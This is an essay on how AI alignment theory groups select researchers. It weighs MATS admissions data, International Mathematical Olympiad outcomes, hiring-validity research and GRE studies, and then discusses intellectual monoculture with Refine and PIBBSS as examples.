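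When the outcome is yes or no, such as admission, a common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure. A test that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. Suppose three admitted applicants scored 8, 6 and 5, and four rejected ones scored 7, 4, 3 and 2. There are 12 ways to pair an admitted applicant with a rejected one, and the admitted applicant scored higher in 10 of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83.

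No alignment theory group appears to have published its applicants' scores on a proof-based test alongside their later work. ARC set puzzles in 2023 and Kosoy set problems for her MATS stream, but neither seems to have reported how well the results predicted research performance. Their samples would probably be too small to give a reliable answer. If a group hired ten people and found a correlation of 0.5 between their scores and later performance, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.86. Claims about whether these tests work are therefore based on impressions and on evidence from other kinds of selection.

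### A coding test at MATS

The closest evidence from within alignment is an analysis of MATS applications, MATS (2026), dated 10 May. Its 31 short studies use applications, mentors' ratings and publication records from several cohorts. It has no named author, and MATS doesn't mention it on its public admissions pages. Its text and tables are inconsistent in places, so the figures below come from the tables.

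MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 cohort. On the theory track, 687 people applied and 229 reached the last stage, where individual streams review applications. At least one stream ranked 75 of them, and 36 got offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of these offers may have come from streams outside theory. Even if all 36 had taken a proof test, the correlation between their scores and their later research performance would have had to be at least about 0.33 to be confidently distinguished from zero.

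They didn't take one, as far as the analysis shows. It most closely examines a coding assessment from CodeSignal, which MATS used in the three cohorts before that one. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores first with who got in and then with how mentors rated the fellows.

| MATS cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows with both scores and ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Plausible range |
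|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

The last column is a 95 per cent interval, worked out with a standard approximation from the correlation and the number of fellows.

People with higher coding scores were more likely to be admitted, but their mentors rated them no higher than those with lower scores. The admission figures are less impressive than they look because reviewers had the coding score among their information, so the AUC of 0.78 may partly reflect their use of it.

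The analysis treats the lack of a link between coding test scores and performance as a robust finding and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS still gives experimental applicants a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for the cohort starting in January 2027. Theory applicants take only a general 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning before they choose streams, although a mentor can set further work. MATS hasn't publicly explained why it kept the coding test.

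### What MATS mentors wanted from mathematicians

A coding test is a poor substitute for a test of writing proofs. The analysis does include mathematics scores, but a language model assigned them by grading each applicant's materials against a rubric, and applicants did not have to prove anything.

These scores mattered a great deal to some mentors. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics had the largest weight of the five attributes used to predict which applicants the experimental interpretability streams would rank. Its coefficient was 1.16, compared with 0.81 for research skills and at most 0.23 for the others. Among applicants with the same marks on the other attributes, those who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had roughly three times the odds of being ranked. For streams that study dangerous capabilities, the weight of mathematics was close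 to zero.

The text describes the weight of mathematics as "strongly negative" for streams on AI control, which is research on how to keep a model in check even if it is misaligned. The table lists the weight as +0.15. Someone who read only the text could conclude that control mentors avoid mathematicians, which the numbers don't support.

MATS gave mathematics 7 per cent of the overall score it used to compare experimental applicants. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, a model fitted to the streams' actual choices would have given it 23 per cent. But the fitted weights predicted those choices only slightly better (an AUC of 0.71 instead of 0.67), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

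All of this is evidence about what mentors want. In May it was too early to know how the 2026 fellows would perform, so it was not yet clear whether the mentors who favoured mathematicians were right.

One comparison used an outside measure of ability, a five-hour research engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI set for applicants to their joint stream. Eighty-seven applicants completed it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that results on the task had a correlation of −0.17 with mathematics scores and 0.15 with coding test scores. Neither is clearly different from zero. I don't think the negative figure counts against mathematicians who want to do theory, because the task tested engineering and everyone who took it had already passed several rounds of selection.

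Another test in the same cohort, which asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, was closer to conceptual work. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47 per cent of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 per cent of those whose answers fell below expectations. The test scores had almost no correlation with the overall application score (0.03), so the test was measuring something different. It is unknown, for the same reason as before, whether what it measured makes people better researchers.

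### How good the mentors' ratings are

A test can't predict performance well if the measure of performance is mostly noise. MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in these ratings. Fellows who scored high on skill also tended to score high on alignment with the mission. This could be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating, but strong fellows may also be good at most things.

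Other measures of success don't agree closely with mentors' ratings. Reviewers also score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between plan scores and mentors' ratings in successive cohorts, and a correlation near zero between plan scores and later publications. It is unclear which of these measures a good admissions test should predict.

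Combining many parts of the application improved prediction somewhat. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the available information together accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The text gives the figure as under 25 per cent, which is wrong for two of them. All three figures overstate how well the model would predict ratings for new fellows, because it was tested on the same people it was fitted to. With seven or more random predictors and only 55 fellows, as in the last cohort, a model would still account for at least 13 per cent of the variation on average.

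MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but these were also measured on the people used to fit the models, and one of the cohorts had 21 people. The most useful predictor in the later cohorts was whether the applicant's existing publications had impressed reviewers. This mildly supports Kosoy's and Timaeus's reliance on past research, although people who already publish may keep publishing whether or not their work is good.

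### How admission can hide a useful test

Range restriction weakens a correlation when researchers can follow only the people with high scores. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it predicts who is best much less well among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

The MATS figures show how large this effect could be. The cohort 9 data allow a true correlation between coding scores and ratings of up to about 0.25 among fellows. Suppose it was 0.25, and suppose admission had halved the spread of coding scores. Among fellows, 1/16 of the variation in ratings (0.25 squared) would be associated with the scores and 15/16 with everything else, a ratio of 1 to 15.

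Scores would be twice as spread out among all applicants, so their part of the variation, which goes with the square of the spread, would be four times as large. If everything else varied as much as before, the ratio of the scores' part to the rest would be 4 to 15. The scores would then account for 4/19 of the variation, which gives a correlation of √(4/19), or about 0.46. With that correlation, the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better researcher about 65 per cent of the time. Finding "no correlation among 71 fellows" is therefore compatible with the test being valuable for admissions.

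That is the most favourable reading, and there are two reasons to doubt it. One is that the correlation runs in the opposite direction in the other two cohorts. The pooled correlation across all three is about −0.09, with a plausible range of −0.23 to 0.05. Doubling the spread would raise the top of that range only to about 0.11.

Admission also probably didn't halve the spread of coding scores. In cohort 9, about one applicant in eight passed, and the AUC was 0.78. If admission was a cut-off on the reviewers' overall opinion and all the distributions were normal, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.54 between that opinion and the coding score. Admission would then have narrowed the spread of coding scores by only about an eighth.

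Reviewers also admitted people with weak coding scores if they were strong elsewhere, which creates a problem that correcting for the narrower spread doesn't fix. Suppose a programme admits anyone whose coding and research marks total at least 12, and a mentor's rating will equal the coding mark plus twice the research mark. Both Fay, with 8 for coding and 4 for research, and Gus, with 4 and 8, just get in. Fay's rating is 16 and Gus's is 20, so the better coder gets the lower rating, even though more coding skill would raise anybody's rating.

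Statisticians call this collider bias, and it can be large in the bell-curve model of cohort 9. If the reviewers' overall opinion correlated at 0.5 with later performance, a true correlation of 0.25 between coding and performance among applicants would appear as about 0.04 among fellows, close to what MATS found.

The analysis therefore gives MATS good reason not to use coding scores to choose between people it would otherwise admit. It can't show what would happen if MATS stopped considering coding and admitted people who can't code. Similarly, if theory groups admitted only people who passed a proof test, their data couldn't show how those who failed would have performed.

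### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The most direct evidence that proof-based tests predict research performance comes from mathematics. Contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad write solutions to six problems, each worth up to seven points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) covers all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, and records their mathematics doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015. Including every contestant avoided the bias of studying only people who had succeeded.

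The average score was about 16 out of 42. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. About 22 per cent of all contestants earned the doctorate, so the increase associated with ten extra points was large. Points on the hardest problems predicted more than points on the easier ones, which suggests that a group can't learn much about its best applicants from a test made up of easy problems.

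The correlation is still modest, at very roughly 0.27. A difference of one standard deviation in score, or 11 points, goes with a difference of 11 percentage points in the chance of a doctorate. But every contestant had already got through a national selection, which makes the correlation more impressive. Even among some of the best young problem-solvers in the world, those who solved more problems tended to go further, so it would be wrong to assume that mathematical ability stops mattering above some threshold.

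A sceptic could reply that the scores predict who wants to be a mathematician. Most contestants never took a mathematics doctorate, and a teenager who loves the subject will probably practise more. A theory group chooses among people who already want to do research, so it needs to know whether scores predict research performance among those people.

Agarwal and Gaule have a partial answer. Medallists who took a doctorate went on to publish more, and to collect more citations, than other people with mathematics doctorates, including graduates of the top ten departments. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of those departments. (Only about 0.2 per cent of the contestants won one, or around nine people, so the exact multiple shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

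Medals might also have caused some of the success by creating opportunities. Gaulé (2018), an early draft of the study, concluded that the link reflected underlying talent rather than early success leading to more success. But opportunity mattered too. At the same score, contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than those from high-income countries.

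For alignment theory, this is decent evidence that a hard proof test would help predict who will prove good theorems, but much weaker evidence that it would predict who will choose good problems. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research involves "conceptualization and hypothesis generation", while an olympiad problem is guaranteed to have a solution. Mathematicians can also recognise a good result fairly reliably, so publications and citations are a reasonable measure of success in their field, but in alignment theory a well-cited theorem may turn out to have no bearing on real AI systems.

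### How well work tests do in other jobs

For about a century, psychologists have measured the validity of hiring methods, meaning how well they predict job performance. The standard summary for many years, published by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter in 1998, ranked work tests and general cognitive ability among the best predictors. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that the summary's estimates of validity were much too high.

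Earlier summaries mistakenly applied the same large correction for range restriction to two kinds of study. The correction suits studies that test applicants and follow the ones who get the job, where the range of scores can be much narrower than among all applicants. But about 80 per cent of studies test people who are already employed. Their employers mostly hired them on other grounds, so their scores are nearly as spread out as applicants' scores would be.

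Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column below converts the new estimates into the chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker, again assuming bell curves.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
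| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, later 0.23 | 60%, later 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The later figure for cognitive ability comes from 113 studies done this century. One suggested explanation for its difference from the earlier figure is that jobs now depend more on teamwork than the manufacturing jobs in the older data did.

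The psychologists In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth dispute the revision, arguing that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, but only if the employer originally chose people by something very similar to the test and turned nearly everyone else away. They think this is implausible for the average study. They advise making no correction without good information about how far selection narrowed the scores, and saying that the uncorrected figure is probably too low. The figure of 0.46 is only an example of a value the data can't exclude, and by that standard nobody should quote it as an estimate for MATS.

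A proof-based test is a work test for the proving part of theory, so 0.33 is a reasonable starting guess for how well it predicts performance. That guess could be too high or too low. The estimates are averages over many kinds of job, few of which resemble open-ended research, and most use supervisors' ratings as the measure of success. Proving is also only one step in theory work. But a fellowship is partly a training programme, and cognitive ability has long been a strong predictor of how well people learn in training, although as of 2023 nobody had rechecked that finding for the same mistake.

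Sackett and colleagues' most useful result for a theory group may be that structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and mark the answers by a fixed scheme, predict performance much better than unstructured conversations. Most of the theory groups that interview applicants don't say which kind they use. The validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80 per cent of settings, so a badly planned one may be worse than a good written test.

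How much a test adds also depends on what else a group knows about its applicants. Sackett and colleagues combined six selection methods and got an overall validity of 0.61. Leaving out the cognitive ability test lowered this only to 0.56, because the other methods already captured most of what it measured. A group with good evidence from past work and a structured interview should probably expect a similarly small gain from adding a test.

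### Subject tests in graduate admission

Physicists have been debating almost the same question about the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a set of standardised tests that many American graduate schools have used for admission. It includes general tests of verbal and quantitative reasoning and a subject test in physics.

In 2015, Emily Levesque and two colleagues looked up the GRE subject test scores of astronomers who had won competitive postdoctoral fellowships. The scores varied widely, and the researchers found no evidence that the test predicted success. The American Astronomical Society then called on departments to drop GRE scores or give them less weight.

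The study looked only at people who had succeeded. If some fellowship winners had low scores, then a low score doesn't rule out success, but determining whether high scorers succeed more often would also require data on people who didn't win. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, used simulations to show how restricted samples can produce misleading correlations.

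The dispute continued in 2019, when Casey Miller and colleagues reported that typical physics admissions criteria, including the subject test, did not predict who would finish a doctorate. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (Weissman, 2019) challenged the analysis, and Miller's group published a response. A later critique, *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions"* (2023), lists the errors alleged in this line of work, including collider bias, mishandled range restriction, a biased way of filling in missing data, and significance tests on small subgroups. Splitting a sample into small enough subgroups will make almost any real effect look insignificant.

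Studies of the GRE general test have a similar problem. Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, gave the test "a low mark" for predicting who finishes a science doctorate. At four state universities, men who left their programmes had higher average quantitative scores than men who finished (742 versus 723 out of 800). But as *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* points out, almost nobody at these universities had a low score. The result shows that something other than test scores separates strong students who finish from strong students who leave, but it doesn't show how students with low scores would have done.

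Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied a programme that avoided much of this problem. Vanderbilt University collected GRE scores from students in a biomedical programme for under-represented groups, but did not use the scores in admissions. They ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile and had no association with success in the doctorate. The study has one of the best designs in the literature, and its result is evidence against the test's predictive value. However, it comes from one programme in a field where much of the work is experimental.

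The 2023 critique cites a study with the opposite result, in which the GRE scores of 138 psychology graduate students correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with how well they learned and used quantitative methods. The two findings can both be true if tests predict performance on tasks that resemble them and predict much less about a whole research career. *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021) describes the same pattern across the sciences, where general GRE scores predict graduate grades better than they predict completion of a doctorate.

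The subject test is a poor model for the tests theory groups might use, since it requires answers rather than proofs, but the pattern probably carries over. A proof test should be best at predicting whether a recruit can prove things, worse at predicting whether they will formalise a vague question well, and worst at predicting whether they will pick a question that matters for AI safety.

### How theory groups could find out

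A group could easily copy the Vanderbilt design. It could give applicants a proof test, seal the answers, choose people on everything else, and mark the tests only after the decisions. Because the scores wouldn't affect who got in, the fellows' scores would be far more spread out than if the test had been used to select them. The drawback is that the group would have to choose people without the test's help for a while, which would make selection harder if the test works.

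A group unwilling to do this could keep a low pass mark and choose at random among applicants close to it. Comparing the research of those admitted near the mark with that of people well above it would show whether higher scores predict better research.

A study needs about 85 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. ARC or CORAL would take decades to recruit that many, but MATS could probably reach that number with three or four cohorts of theory fellows if the streams agreed on a common test. Range restriction would be much less of a problem if MATS also followed the applicants it rejects, since many of them will do research elsewhere and their papers are public.

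The harder decision is what to count as success. Mentors' ratings are available as soon as the fellowship ends but have all the weaknesses of the current ones. Counting publications takes longer and favours work that is easy to publish. It might be better to have several researchers from different groups read each person's best piece of work after two or three years, without knowing that person's test score. They would judge separately whether the mathematics is right and whether the problem was worth solving. If the scores predicted the first judgement but not the second, a group could use its proof test to find people who can prove things, but would need other evidence of research taste.

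## Whom a mathematical gate turns away, and whether groups become too alike

Even a proof test that perfectly predicted who will prove good theorems could turn away some of a group's best applicants, because proving is only part of the work. How many it turns away depends on how mathematical and conceptual ability combine, and Abram Demski has published a simple rule for how they do.

### What a gate does under Demski's rule

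In his MATS listing, Demski describes fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. He expects an excellent philosopher with almost no mathematics to struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and an excellent mathematician with no philosophy to struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. He says either could still be an "OK fit", although a strict product would put both near zero. The rule is very approximate, but it is precise enough to show what happens when a group sets a minimum for mathematics alone.

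Suppose 1,000 people apply. Each has a score from 0 to 1 for mathematics and another for philosophy, every score is equally likely, and neither score gives any information about the other. Call a candidate strong if the product is at least 0.5. Someone with 0.8 for mathematics then needs at least 0.625 for philosophy, and has a 37.5 per cent chance of reaching it. In general, an applicant with a mathematics score of m, where m is at least 0.5, has a chance of 1 − 0.5/m of being strong. Adding this up over all the values of m from 0.5 to 1 gives

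0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 0.153,

so about 153 of the 1,000 are strong.

Suppose the group now admits only people who score 0.8 or more for mathematics. 200 applicants pass. The same calculation, starting from 0.8, gives 0.2 − 0.5 ln 1.25, or about 0.088, so 88 of the 200 are strong. The gate raises the share of strong candidates from 15 to 44 per cent, but it also rejects 65 strong candidates.

Those 65 are unusually good at philosophy, with an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the strong candidates who pass and 0.5 for everyone who passes. Hana, who scores 0.75 in mathematics and 0.95 in philosophy, is rejected with a product of 0.71, while Ivo, who scores 0.85 and 0.3, passes with a product of 0.26.

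| Minimum mathematics score | Applicants who pass | Strong candidates who pass | Share of passes who are strong | Strong candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 153 | 15% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 153 | 31% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 106 | 42% | 47 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 88 | 44% | 65 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 47 | 47% | 106 |

A minimum mathematics score of 0.5 halves the number of applicants without excluding any strong candidates, because an applicant who scores lower cannot reach a product of 0.5 with any philosophy score. Most of the harm comes from high minimums. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the share of strong candidates among those who pass by three percentage points but excludes another 41 of them. No minimum on mathematics alone can raise that share above half, since even an applicant with a perfect mathematics score has a 50 per cent chance of scoring too low in philosophy.

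The gate works better if the two skills go together. Suppose half the applicants are exactly as good at one as at the other, and the rest are as before, which gives a correlation of 0.5. There are now 223 strong candidates. Of these, 144 pass, making up 72 per cent of the 200 who pass, but the gate still rejects the other 79. If half the applicants instead have opposite scores (0.9 for one skill means 0.1 for the other), only 22 per cent of those who pass are strong. Nobody seems to have measured the real correlation among applicants. MATS's test of judging a research direction hardly correlated with its overall application score. This is only slight evidence that the skills are separate, because mathematics made up very little of that score.

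The number of places matters as much as the height of the gate. About 21 of the original 1,000 applicants have a product of 0.8 or more. All of them must have at least 0.8 for mathematics, so the gate rejects none of them. A group with two vacancies, and some good way of finding the best people among the 200, therefore loses nothing by it. A programme with 100 places loses a lot. (A real test also measures mathematics with some error, and about six of the 21 have true scores within 0.1 of the line, so a few might fail on the day.)

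This defence of the high gate relies on the scale stopping at 1. If a few people are several times better at philosophy than an excellent applicant, they could be strong applicants overall even with quite weak mathematics, and a small group would want them most. Demski's willingness to consider a philosopher with almost no mathematics makes more sense if such people exist.

### The charge of monoculture

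The gate in this model makes people more alike only in mathematical ability. Everyone admitted is in the top fifth for mathematics, but their philosophy scores vary as much as the applicants' did. So if people in theory groups think alike, either mathematical training also shapes opinions or something other than the gate is the cause.

*Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the field's lack of diversity to a shared reading list. It says people in the field don't think newcomers are worth talking to until they have absorbed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. It argues that the less varied people's intellectual backgrounds are, the more likely it is that "everyone is making correlated mistakes". Its example comes from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued that the classic arguments had failed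 to distinguish clearly between a sudden jump to human-level AI and a sudden jump from there to superintelligence, and so had made the second seem more likely than it was.

Correlated mistakes can do a lot of damage. Suppose each of three colleagues has a 30 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If they think identically, they will all miss it 30 per cent of the time, and hiring a fourth person like them won't help. Hiring a weaker colleague who misses 60 per cent of flaws, but independently of the others, lowers the chance that everyone misses it to 18 per cent. This is the best argument for sometimes taking the applicant with the lower score. It assumes that the new colleague can follow the plan and that the others will listen. It also applies more to choosing problems than to checking proofs,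 where three similar mathematicians will usually find any gap.

A researcher who replied to the essay introduced the word "monoculture" and denied that the field was so much of one. The researcher had started on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, disliked MIRI's approach, and brought a feel for numerical algorithms and for how arguments change when every calculation contains some error. Another commenter pointed out that many leading researchers know Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views well but accept only parts of them.

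Neither side of that exchange was talking about mathematics requirements. The numerical analyst's case suggests that an unusual mathematical background can add variety, while a philosopher who had read all the same books might add less than hoped.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety as a whole is too insular, describing "a small, homogeneous community" that drives much of society's preparation for advanced AI. Its evidence is mostly social and financial. Researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, date one another, and publish on forums that their friends moderate. The article calls for more outside scrutiny, which a theory group could arrange without changing whom it hires.

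Adam Shimi, who was at the AI safety company Conjecture and about to start a training programme there, came closest to criticising the mathematics requirement itself. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he listed "You need to master maths and philosophy" among the misguided requirements he kept hearing, because a lot of good conceptual work uses only the basics of both. He saw a separate problem in mentorship, which is that newcomers who learn the field from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's assumptions about what the alignment problem is, and then find it hard to look for a very different approach. If he was right, a group could drop its mathematics test and still produce people who think like their mentors.

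### How a group could drift towards one type

Some people never apply. *More academic diversity in alignment*, by someone involved with effective altruism student groups, describes students who could believe that AI is the world's most important problem and still conclude that technical work on it isn't for them because they lack a mathematics or machine learning background. Careers advice made this worse by listing existing research agendas without mentioning that people could start new ones. *You don't need to be a genius to be in AI safety* adds that people are more likely to think of men as "brilliant", a stereotype that begins in childhood. If so, an advertisement that seems to ask for brilliance will put off more women than men.

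A fair test can't correct for suitable people not applying. If 100 mathematicians and 100 philosophers would suit a fellowship, but 60 of the mathematicians and only 10 of the philosophers apply, a test that treated every applicant fairly would still leave six mathematicians for every philosopher. The evidence that this happens in alignment theory is one observer's intuition, and applicant data can't show it because the people concerned never applied. It is plausible, though, because several groups' published requirements are milder than their reputation.

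Credentials can also stand in for skill. But the 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders John Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 cared most about whether they, or a colleague whose judgement they trusted, had worked with the candidate, more than about credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were nearly worthless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Alex Altair similarly told Transformer that when choosing people for Dovetail, he needs to vet strangers, while with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier".

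Selecting people through acquaintances favours those who already live near people in the field. Selecting by publications favours people from rich countries, since olympiad contestants from poor countries went on to publish less than contestants from rich ones with the same scores. A group that asks for publications will turn away some people whom a proof test would have let in, which critics of mathematical entry requirements tend to overlook. An anonymously marked set of problems may be the fairest way in for a talented person in a poor country who knows nobody in the field.

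Markers could favour applicants who reason as they do, even if names are removed from the answers. One applicant might refute a claim with a short algebraic counterexample, while another describes a physical system in which it fails. Both answers may be right, but a marker trained in algebra will probably find the first clearer. Mathematics professors often disagree about the same proof, so taste could affect marks considerably. No alignment group appears to have checked whether this happens in its own marking. A simple check would be to give the same 20 answers to a logician and a physicist and compare their rankings.

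Groups become alike most slowly through their research agendas. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) reports on 31 interviews with leading people in the field. It calls strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments "Connectors", and people who run experiments quickly and learn from each one "Iterators". Most small organisations had formed around a single Connector with a definite vision, who then wanted staff to carry it out and had little use for a second Connector. The staff choose problems they are good at, and the organisation then advertises for the skills those problems require. After a few rounds of hiring, nobody is left who would have chosen different problems.

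ARC's move from prose arguments to theorems fits this description. It also fits a more flattering account, in which ARC found that prose wasn't settling its questions and switched to a method that would. An outsider can't easily tell which account is true, and both may be.

### What is known about who is there

MATS lists five mentors for ARC. Their backgrounds are in set theory, computational complexity, statistical physics, statistical learning theory, and interpreting neural networks through compact proofs and singular learning theory. All five backgrounds are heavily mathematical, and none is in philosophy, biology or social science.

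Whether that makes them alike depends on what one is worried about. A set theorist and a statistical physicist expect very different things of an argument, and the physicist will happily use an approximation that the set theorist wants proved. That difference is useful in a group trying to make estimates rigorous, but it is less likely to help if the doubtful claim is that such estimates would make a real AI system safe. Still, David Matolcsi found the weak point in ARC's earlier plan while working there, so people with similar training can disagree about fundamentals.

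*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 researchers across the wider alignment field. Most were under 30, 84 per cent were men, and only four people called themselves conservative. The survey also gives a ratio of about nine men for every woman, which is consistent if around 7 per cent gave some other answer. More than 55 per cent agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, although they had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm. In written comments, some called the community small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers.

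Respondents also overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much their colleagues valued hard work and collaboration. If the members of a group make this mistake, they could set a harder test than any of them wants because each thinks the others insist on it.

Women in the survey were slightly less likely than men to think that alignment researchers need a background in mathematics, computing, physics or engineering. If the difference held up, it would mean that a group's make-up affects its opinion of such a requirement. But the sample probably contained about a dozen women, so chance could easily explain the difference.

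The survey is poor evidence about theory groups. Berg and colleagues work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment and so has an interest in finding that the field is too narrow. They recruited nearly everyone through LessWrong, the forum where much of the field talks, which would make any sample look more alike. Respondents named neither MIRI nor ARC's theory team as an employer, and theory was the least popular kind of research in the survey. Few of these people can have got their jobs by passing a proof test. If they are still mostly young men with similar politics, something other than a mathematical gate has produced that pattern.

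A proof test wouldn't correct the gender imbalance either. About one in ten contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a girl, roughly the proportion of women in the survey, so a theory group that rewards competition skill would be choosing from a similarly lopsided pool. That is a reason to prefer problems on which competition training gives little advantage, such as repairing a vague claim.

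### Refine

Shimi's programme, Refine, tried to recruit differently. It ran from August to October 2022 with five participants and aimed to create conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Shimi looked for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for unusual ideas, then for some understanding of the alignment problem, and didn't list mathematics as a criterion.

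Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone could know that an AI is safe. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas for Shimi to criticise, then either developed an idea further or wrote up what they had learned and dropped it. He acted as a general mentor to everyone to avoid passing on one researcher's picture of the problem. A grant covered their stipends, travel and housing.

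Shimi judged in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that the programme had scored nought out of five. Two participants were pursuing their research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt the need to learn more before working on alignment directly. He announced no further cohorts.

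He blamed much of the failure on recruitment. Refine had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat servers, so it drew applicants who were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was "no way" it would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. None of the five was British or American, which was unusual, but two already knew the field well and two more had thought a lot about alignment on their own. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who could generate their own ideas, admit mistakes and put up with the difficulties of independent research.

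Refine is therefore weak evidence about whether people without mathematics can do good conceptual work, since it didn't try to find such people. It is better evidence that dropping a mathematics requirement doesn't by itself produce a varied group, because the same people apply if the advertisement goes to the same places.

The score is also harsh, because very few people in any field invent a radically new agenda, and hardly any do so in three months. The participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum. Several established researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though some participants had already been working on it and other researchers were less complimentary. At least one participant, Linda Linsefors, was still active in 2026, as a mentor at a new theory seminar.

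By the time he wrote the verdict, Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of producing new researchers and hoping they would find the right direction, because it leaves the hardest question, what needs doing, to somebody else. One can accept that objection and still want variety, but it means the number of new agendas is a poor measure of progress toward solving alignment.

### PIBBSS

The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruited from further outside the usual fields. It rests on the idea that people who study brains, ecosystems or economies know things about intelligent behaviour that alignment researchers don't. Its first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from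 economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science.

PIBBSS's organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They thought that 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk, and that the fellowship made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about the subject. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six said it was better.

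These are the organisers' own estimates, and they also reported weaknesses. Fellows produced too little that anyone else could read. The organisers suspected this was partly because fellows, out of academic habit, aimed for papers when a forum post would have been quicker. Some fellows who worked on approaches based on present-day machine learning didn't know enough about it, and the programme failed to teach them. The programme also attracted few theorists of law, politics or institutions.

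PIBBSS also screened applicants, and looked for graduate-level research experience in some relevant field. After the first year its organisers expected to be stricter about this, since fellows with little research experience had found the summer harder. By 2024 the fellows were more senior, and the organisers credited this for more sophisticated and complete research. One mentor called a result "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, which is decent praise for newcomers to that field.

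So the programme that has done most to widen the range of disciplines still requires a research record. Its experience supports requirements like Timaeus's, under which applicants need research experience but not theorems. It does not support the idea that a theory group could do without demanding standards.

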